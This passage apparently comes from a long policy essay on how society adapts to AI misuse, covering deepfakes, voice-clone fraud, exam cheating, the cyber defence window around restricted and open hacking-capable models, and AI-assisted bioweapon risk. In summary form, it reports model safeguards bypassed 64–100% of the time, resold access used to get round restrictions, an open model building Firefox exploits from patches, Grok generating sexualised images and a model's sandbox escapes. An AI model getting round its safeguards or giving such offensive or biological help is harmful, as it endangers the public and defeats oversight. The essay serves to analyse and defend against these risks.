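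Much of the difficulty lies in getting foreign platforms and sites to cooperate. Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to 58% of them. Overseas sites rarely remove videos when the regulator asks, an official told The Korea Times (*As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, 2026). The regulator can then ask Korean internet providers to block access, but the original stays online.

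The offenders police can catch are often teenagers, who made up 59% of the suspects in deepfake cases in the latest crackdown. A Seoul police officer said at a forum in August that many young suspects had treated the fakes as entertainment to share with friends and had not realised how serious the offence was. Police now also send officers into schools, because a penalty cannot deter people who have never heard of it.

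### Cloned voices and bank payments

Impersonation fraud is easier for institutions to address in one respect, because the thief has to move money through a bank. In one of the first publicly reported cases, in 2019, criminals cloned an executive's voice and persuaded a British energy firm to send them €220,000. In early 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with faked versions of his finance chief and other colleagues.

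The usual defence against voice-cloning fraud is a call-back rule, which predates the technology. An employee who gets an unexpected request for money rings the person back on a number already on file, so she doesn't have to judge whether the voice sounded right. A manager at Ferrari improvised a similar check in 2024 when a caller imitated his chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. A company can adopt a call-back rule in a day, without waiting for a legislature, but employees have to follow it even when someone who sounds like the boss is in a hurry.

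Private customers have no finance department to check their payments, so Britain has placed duties on banks. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending a payment within the country, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Reimbursement does not recover the stolen money, but it gives the receiving bank a reason to find and close accounts that thieves use. In the same month, the government let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before, which gives the customer time to call the relative who supposedly needs the money.

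Losses to this kind of fraud in Britain fell from £583.2 million in 2021 to £485.2 million in 2022, £459.7 million in 2023 and £450.7 million in 2024, according to the banking trade body UK Finance. Voice cloning became cheap and easy over the same years, so better payment controls may have more than offset its effect. However, nearly all of the fall came before the new duties took effect, when banks were following a voluntary code from 2019 and checking that the name on an account matched the payee. The totals also do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not.

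In the United States, by contrast, losses that victims of internet crime reported to the FBI rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024. These figures cover everything from fake investments to ransomware, so the comparison is weak evidence about British rules in particular.

Banks have been slower to give up voice authentication, which identifies customers by their voices. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI copy of his voice. A year later, OpenAI urged banks to phase out the method when it previewed its own voice-cloning system. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint to move large sums.

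The platforms where scammers find their victims have had even fewer duties than the banks. The FTC's rule against impersonating governments and businesses took effect in April 2024. In September 2026, the agency was still asking the public whether to update the rule to address the platforms' role, according to Newsroom America.

### Essays, exams and learning

Schools reacted to ChatGPT within weeks of OpenAI releasing it on 30 November 2022, though not very well. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks from January to May 2023, but pupils could still use it on phones and home computers.

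Many teachers turned to software that claims to recognise AI writing. OpenAI's own detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it after six months because of low accuracy. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by foreign learners of English and found that, on average, they attributed 61% of the essays to AI. An honest student with a plain vocabulary was therefore more likely to be flagged than a student who cheated and asked the chatbot for a livelier style.

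In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to online exams at the University of Reading on behalf of 33 invented students. The human markers, who did not know about the test, did not flag 94% of the AI-written answers and on average gave them higher grades than real students got.

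Universities can change the task, which the police cannot do. The University of Sydney has moved towards using supervised assessments to test what students can do alone and generally allowing AI in the rest. This spares teachers from policing a rule they cannot enforce, but rooms and invigilators cost money, and a supervised exam is too short for an essay that requires weeks of reading.

Supervision can also fail. The newspaper that carried 김's report also reported that the top scorer in South Korea's 2026 tax accountants' exam turned himself in to the police and confessed to cheating with an electronic device and generative AI. Meanwhile, invigilators for the national university entrance exam worried that they could not spot such devices by eye.

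Supervised exams can make grades meaningful again without restoring the learning behind them. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A second group, whose chatbot gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI. The exam revealed the first group's loss and the redesigned chatbot prevented one in the second group, but pupils at home can still use an ordinary chatbot.

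### What sets the pace

The delays in these cases range from weeks to most of a decade.

| Problem | Early wide or prominent misuse | Response in force | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual deepfakes in the United States | December 2017 | Federal crime, May 2025; removal duty, May 2026 | 7 to 8 years |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Filter on the Grok account, mid-January 2026 | About 3 weeks |
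| Voice-clone fraud in Britain | 2019 | Reimbursement duty, October 2024 | About 5 years |
| Chatbot essays in New York schools | December 2022 | Network block, January 2023 (later dropped) | About 1 month |

The technology explains little of this variation in response times, since Grok and the Reddit users' software did much the same thing to the women in the pictures. The visibility of the harm explains more. Grok posted its images publicly under its own name, so journalists could count them, and a bank learns of a fraud as soon as the customer complains. But a woman may not learn for months that a fake nude of her was shared in a private chat, and a teacher may never learn which essays a chatbot wrote.

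Laws and institutions also adjust more easily when it is clear who must act. In Britain, the two banks involved in a scam payment each owe half the reimbursement, even if they disagree about who was at fault. The American state laws that don't define "creator" leave courts to decide who is responsible case by case. In the Grok affair, one company owned the chatbot, the website and the servers, so it could not plausibly shift responsibility to anyone else.

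Once a law passes, enforcing it takes staff and time. South Korean police arrested 877 people through 879 undercover investigations in one year. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of removals on any of the three sites they studied, even after publication had become a federal crime. Police who can find an offender at home may still fail against a website abroad. British payment rules work partly because both banks are in Britain, and they do not cover transfers to foreign accounts.

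The fastest lasting response in the table was a technical safeguard. X changed what its model would do and who could use it, and society's role was to make the company act. Minnesota's ban on nudification software, the removal of apps from stores and the blocking of foreign websites are similar because they make the AI tool harder to reach. A supervised exam does the same on a small scale by taking chatbots away from everybody in one room for three hours.

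Call-back rules, shared liability for fraud, and arrests of people who order fakes of their classmates do not depend on control of any model. A payment delay also works just as well if the thief cloned the voice on his own computer, because it slows the payment itself. In finance, such measures can provide much of the protection, because the thief needs the bank to send the money. But a man can make a fake nude at home without anyone's help, and once he shares it, the police still have to find him and the platform has up to 48 hours to remove it.

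## Is there time to prepare before a capability spreads?

Congress, X and the British banks all responded to AI misuse after it had begun. Society could gain time by starting earlier, while only one or two companies have a new capability but people can already see how criminals would use it. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, and it lasts until the capability reaches models that anyone can get.

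Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer before a capability spreads. Developers can delay wide availability, for example by waiting some months before they publish an open version. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a new model helps novices with a dangerous task. Toner supports short delays but rejects trying to keep a fixed level of capability out of circulation permanently. In cybersecurity, she would use the time to prepare the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest AI into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack.

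Whether the buffer is long enough comes down to a subtraction:

time to spare = warning before the capability exists + lag until it spreads − time to put a defence in place

Toner warns that there may not be enough time. Someone might discover a technique that makes already published models much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare. Operators of power and water systems might take too long to change their practices. She doubts society would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years, during economic and political upheaval.

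Cybersecurity is a good test of her idea because in 2026 one company deliberately created a buffer, and others measured much of what happened during it.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and then, without human help, build exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model.

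By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In early June, Davison reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) that Anthropic was extending the programme to more organisations.

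Some doubted that Mythos was special. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic public relations move and denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models did. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of public evidence for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

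An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender can fix a flaw without one. So if Ho is right, restricting the model hindered most defenders fairly little while withholding the ability to exploit flaws, which attackers needed more.

The jump is a bad sign for forecasting, though. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected a model this good at exploitation in about November 2026, two months after a broadly similar model became free to download.

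### From April to late August

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Amazon's researchers soon bypassed the new safeguards, but Anthropic could still suspend the model.

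Nobody can do that with GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The company let selected security partners test the model for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By the end of August, anyone could download them.

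Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they concede that the model can help defenders. If they are right about the model's abilities, the time to prepare that began in April lasted about 140 days.

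Other measurements of the lag give somewhat different results. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3's score on a combined index of hacking tests with the scores of earlier closed models and finds a lag of six to seven months. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so on this measure GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with that model.

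Government testers found shorter lags for the models that came just before. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking in June as Claude Opus 4.6 had been in February.

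### How long one repair takes

One way to check whether these lags are long enough is to follow a single flaw in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Somebody has to find the flaw, check that it is real and report it. The maintainers then write a fix, called a patch. For the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, this took two weeks on average. Finally, users have to install the patch. To give them time, the finder by convention keeps the details secret for about 45 days after the patch comes out.

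Writing and installing the patch therefore take about 59 days, which leaves the rest of the buffer for finding, checking and reporting the flaw.

| Buffer | Length in days | Days left for finding, checking and reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai's two-week delay alone | 14 | None (45 too few) |
| Shortest lag in AISI's range | about 120 | about 61 |
| Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights | about 140 | about 81 |
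| Barry's latest estimate | about 195 | about 136 |

All of these buffers except the two-week delay leave ample time to fix one flaw. Two weeks is only long enough to write the average patch. But the 45 days are an allowance, not a measurement of what users do. A browser may update itself within a week, while a hospital may run a scanner for years without updating its software.

### How much Glasswing repaired

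The bigger difficulty is that the same few people have to handle thousands of flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a finder publishes the details, and it was still early in that period. Even so, several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

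By 2 November the queue was much longer. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for flaws of every severity that its models have found in open-source software:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and under 2% of everything the models had flagged. In early September, just after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the dashboard showed 421 patches for 26,153 possible flaws. From then until November, maintainers patched about 25 flaws a week. At that pace, they would need more than three years to clear the reports already waiting, and Anthropic keeps sending more.

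The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) examined findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers agreed that only 51.3% were that serious. In November, Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms [sic] Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that attackers were known to have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Those 442 flaws are already public, so they show little about what attackers could do with the ones still in the backlog.

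False alarms also add to maintainers' work, because someone has to read every report. When Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner for their own projects, the team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck also disputes the number of patches, because Anthropic's detailed public ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. The difference may be partly because the ledger lists fewer than a fifth of the findings, but outsiders cannot use it to confirm the higher total.

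Organisations that repair their own software can move much faster. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributed the speed to the customers fixing their own code. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). All these organisations had similar tools, so the difference in speed depends mostly on who has paid staff and the authority to change the code.

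The value of a longer buffer depends on how quickly maintainers can write patches. If Z.ai had waited another month, maintainers finishing 25 patches a week would have completed about 110 more. Doubling the number of people who write patches might have helped more than doubling the delay.

### The patch gap

A patch protects only the people who install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real damage comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap. During this gap, an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong with the old version.

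Turning a published security fix into a working attack used to take considerable skill. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether the AI model GLM-5.3 could do it with fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. They obtained a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer if the victim just visited a web page. The runs took 12 to 48 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent over $100,000 on the whole project.

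Firefox was well maintained. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview's help and was sending users weekly updates. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about the same in total but failed, so well-maintained software can still resist such attempts. Ament and colleagues do not treat that failure as strong evidence of safety, because a better open model or more careful instructions might succeed.

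An attacker with an open model may need only two days to recover the details of a flaw from its patch, whereas the 45-day allowance assumes that those details stay secret long enough for users to update. Developers can keep a fix private until they are ready to release it, but this is hard for open-source projects, which normally work in public.

### The autumn attacks

Attacks rose soon after, and on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

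According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is a rise from fewer than 7 a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate them from the rest. The count can also jump when a single flaw in widely used software leads many companies to report at once.

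On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as reported in Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The warning does not show how many attacks succeeded, but it suggests that the attackers were not limiting themselves to easy victims.

The timing of the rise fits the end of the buffer, since September was the first full month in which anyone could download GLM-5.3. It does not prove that GLM-5.3 caused the rise, because older open models were already available and some attackers were using closed models through resold accounts.

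The NCSC's judgement is the best evidence for adaptation. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all AI-assisted attacks, an organisation that takes them does not depend on controls on anyone's model. However, the agency could judge only the attacks it had seen. Skilful attacks are harder to notice, so the known cases may overrepresent clumsy ones.

Some defenders of open models had expected the world to cope. Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter on open models, had argued in the early autumn that even an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in kind. Many critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, and emergency responders were reportedly overstretched, in what some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber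 risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

### Why the known defences were missing

Most of the precautions that would have stopped the autumn attacks are old. In May Anthropic advised organisations to install updates faster, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep full records of network activity, and acknowledged that none of this was new. An organisation that had ignored such advice for ten years was unlikely to start following it because of a five-month buffer.

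In the past, poor security often did a firm little harm. A skilled criminal can attack only so many places in a week, so a small firm might go unharmed for years because nobody had tried to attack it. When AI reduces the effort each attempt takes, attackers can try the small firm too. The firm's defences are no worse than before, but it is no longer protected by being too much trouble to attack, and it may not realise this until the attacks come.

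Other organisations know what to do but cannot do it quickly. Power and water companies, for example, are slow to install security patches. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot adapt that fast.

Project Glasswing's first partners were organisations whose software many others use, and it was not designed to reach such places directly. This was a sensible choice because one repair at Mozilla protects everybody who updates Firefox, but a clinic that postpones its updates gains nothing until it installs them. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued for giving advanced defensive tools to small security teams and open-source developers instead of leaving them with a few companies. Z.ai was right that these groups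 had been left out, though it had a commercial interest in saying so and its solution gave the same tools to attackers.

Businesses are also adding new weaknesses while they repair old ones. Researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that many of the flaws the researchers had disclosed privately were still unfixed in late November.

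### Restricted access as the source of the buffer

Maintainers had the months between April and late August to make repairs because Anthropic used a technical safeguard: it kept the weights of Mythos Preview and chose who could use the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 7 April, attackers would have had the model on the same day as Mozilla. All the repairs made before an open equivalent appeared were adaptation, but they depended on the time that the safeguard provided. Toner accepts this dependence and counts the usual practice of keeping the newest models private as a valuable form of delay.

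A safeguard of this kind protects society only until the next developer reaches the same level of capability. Anthropic could decide when the buffer began, but its end depended on a competitor in another country. Z.ai waited only two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3.

Society may not have needed the time. If Lambert is right, the world could have coped with an open Mythos in April with more incidents but no disaster, and adaptation would deserve more credit than the story of Glasswing suggests. The NCSC's statement partly supports him, because organisations with good security could apparently have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw. But the statement also implies that many others were unprepared in November, after seven months of public warnings. The extra time seems to have been most useful to software makers that could act on it and least useful to users who were already behind on security.

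### Defending with the stronger model

A common reply is that defenders do not have to finish within one buffer, because by the time most attackers get a model, defenders will always have a better one. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's November model finds flaws better than its predecessor. A month earlier, the company had combined its programmes for defenders into three levels of access. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes this as an attempt to reach more defenders.

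The reply is most convincing for new software. A developer who checks a program with the strongest model before releasing it can remove flaws that a weaker model might have found later, so nobody has to install a patch for them. If developers did this routinely, attackers using older models would find less and less to exploit. Anthropic expects important code to eventually be much safer than it is today.

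Toner thinks the method can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as only one part of using the buffer. A better model doesn't help a volunteer who already has more reports than he can read, and may even add to them. It also can't install an update at a hospital that cannot stop its equipment. Attackers with a weaker model can also use each published patch to locate the flaw it fixes, which is how GLM-5.3 got into Firefox.

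Defenders don't lead on every measure either. GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, above both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. Open models this capable can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face did not need to be on any company's list of approved partners to use it.

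The defenders' lead also depends on keeping the stronger model away from attackers, which requires the same access restrictions that created the buffer. Some of the attackers that the NCSC described in November had already got around those restrictions. They could buy access to a closed model from a reseller, so they had not waited for an open one to catch up.

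## Which harms can adaptation not contain?

In most of the cases so far, society adapted after somebody had been hurt. Abigail Roberson got nothing, but New York's new law protected the next woman whose face an advertiser wanted to use. Arup lost $25 million, and other companies could learn from its case to call back to check before paying. This kind of adaptation works only if a society survives the early harms, learns what caused them, and responds before the next ones arrive. Fraud, fake pictures and most cyberattacks meet this condition.

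Adaptation cannot contain some harms. A single attack may be so destructive that no lesson from it could make up for the damage, or the damage may be irreversible by the time anybody notices. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some risks could do permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly. They give the example of a large labour market disruption, which could cause unrest that governments would find harder to deal with than the initial job losses.

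### A thousand attempts

Suppose that 1,000 people try, independently of one another, to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

To hold that figure to 1%, a society would have to cut each person's chance to about 0.001%, a hundredth of what it was.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
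| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Preventing nine out of ten otherwise successful thefts would be a great result for a bank. The same reduction in successful attempts moves a society down one row of the table, where 1,000 attempts still carry almost a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

If nobody can withdraw a capability, attempts to misuse it also add up over the years. Mcmurchie (2026) points out in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that biological help from a current model would be just as deadly in 2035. A software exploit, by contrast, loses most of its value once everybody has installed the patch.

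The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 99% chance that society's defences stop every attempt, and a 1% chance that they contain a gap that lets each attempt succeed with 10% probability. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 1%. If the gap does exist, about 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Real attackers face many of the same obstacles, so the actual risk is probably somewhere between the two cases.

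Nobody knows how many people would try, either. Toner opposes long-term restrictions on access to AI but accepts that there are enough terrorist groups to expect attempts, that society cannot yet reliably prevent them, and that a single attempt might kill thousands or millions of people.

### How much AI helps a novice

Biological weapons are the clearest case, because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker stops. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. These decisions reflect uncertainty and do not show that the models helped.

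In the best direct test, the organisation Active Site in 2025 gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete practical tasks modelled on work with viruses. Some could use AI chatbots and the others only the internet. The result was reassuring, as the two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. One interpretation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily learn from text.

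Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 chatbot users as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

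But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of all 56. The chatbots had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial to find more benefit from AI. A trial could still prove them wrong, but their prediction makes the earlier result much less reassuring.

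Other assessments reach similar conclusions. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard for society. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) holds that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological, chemical or digital attack as a credible concern.

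Scientists may be a greater worry than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users had hidden which countries they were in. Such research may have an innocent purpose, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the users even though no law required it to. It could block them only because the conversations took place on its own servers.

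### Why attackers have the advantage

A RAND report by Aveggio and colleagues, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), compares attackers and defenders in five respects and finds that attackers have the advantage in four. Turner (2025) summarises these four in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. A pathogen spreads faster than researchers can produce a cure, which is the advantage Hendrycks and colleagues stress. An attack also costs far less than vaccines and stockpiles, which a government must keep paying for indefinitely. Defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and altered versions of them, while an attacker needs only one. An attacker can also fail repeatedly and try again.

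Defenders' only advantage is better access to money, equipment and knowledge, because attackers must work in secret. Aveggio and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as the technology gets cheaper. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange calls their report the best investigation of the subject he has seen and agrees that biology favours attackers.

But the four-to-one count does not measure how much each item matters. Having to work in secret can be enough to make a well-funded group fail. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists. It tried for years to use biological agents and killed nobody with them, although it did kill people with nerve gas. Being able to choose among 1,500 pathogens also gives an attacker no advantage against a defence that works on all of them, such as a good mask or clean air.

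Some people hope that new technology will shift the advantage from attackers to defenders. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling it "conceivable" that improvements could shift biology in favour of defence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to biological defence deserves at least as much attention as its dangers.

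### Defences that do not depend on the model

Toner lists four kinds of protection that would work whichever AI model an attacker used: screening of orders for synthetic DNA, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines or drugs that governments could produce quickly. She says she is no expert and offers the list as a sketch. All four already exist, so their record gives some idea of what they could do.

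The first defense is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence belongs to something dangerous. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed to do this, estimates that they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. Their screening might stop 80% of attackers if attackers picked suppliers at random, but an attacker can look for a company outside the consortium.

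AI has also made it harder to screen DNA orders. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software often missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) want American law to require screening of both customers and sequences, and want the screening to consider what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. They would also extend the checks to buyers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

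If an attack gets past screening, someone still has to notice it quickly. Sewage carries traces of many infections, sometimes before patients see a doctor, and a laboratory can read all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing only for known viruses. But about a fifth of American homes use septic tanks instead of sewers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for legal requirements on how much of the country sewage monitoring covers and how quickly it detects an outbreak, and for a fund that would release emergency money automatically.

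Vaccines arrive much later. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine two days later. No Western regulator authorised a COVID-19 vaccine until 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared, when Britain approved Pfizer and BioNTech's. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, so an AI system that designs vaccines faster would have saved almost none of it. At the end of 2021, about half of the world's people had completed a first course, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose, according to Our World in Data.

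The international vaccine coalition CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days, which is still a long time in an outbreak that grows exponentially. If 100 cases double every week and nothing slows the spread, there are about 2 million after 100 days. If a monitoring system raises the alarm three weeks earlier, when there are only 12 or 13 cases, there are about 250,000 cases 100 days after the alarm. Early detection therefore helps a great deal, but mainly if people can slow the spread while they wait for the vaccine.

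Masks can protect people from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone has identified the pathogen. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of fine particles if it fits properly. The difficulty is having enough of them. In March 2020, the US health department told CNBC that it had about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need over a year of a severe pandemic.

| Defence | When it can help | Main gap |
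| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA screening | Before an attack | Suppliers that do not screen; benchtop machines |
| Monitoring | Early in an outbreak | Places without sewers or testing |
| Respirators | At once, if people have them | Stocks, fit and willingness to wear them |
| Vaccines | After 11 months in 2020; target of 100 days | Manufacturing, poorer countries, refusal |

The gaps in the table come mostly from a lack of money and organisation, and governments could close many of them. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that there is still time to build such layers before AI-enabled weapons become a proven danger. With good screening, early warning and a respirator in every home, an attack might cause a contained outbreak instead of a pandemic. But only screening acts before release. The other measures reduce deaths after people have begun to fall ill, and the first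 victims of a lethal pathogen cannot benefit from what others learn.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues evidently do not think resilience alone is enough. Despite their title, their first recommendation is federal regulation of the most advanced AI models and automated laboratories, followed by mandatory testing before release.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) examines the general form of this problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that do good, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not invented such a technology yet, but it would have no way to uninvent one.

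His main illustration is an alternative history in which anybody could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Sooner or later, some small group would have destroyed a city, and then another group would have destroyed another. Real nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known that in advance.

Bostrom argues that the danger comes from a black ball combined with the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, or solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves this condition.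 By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true.

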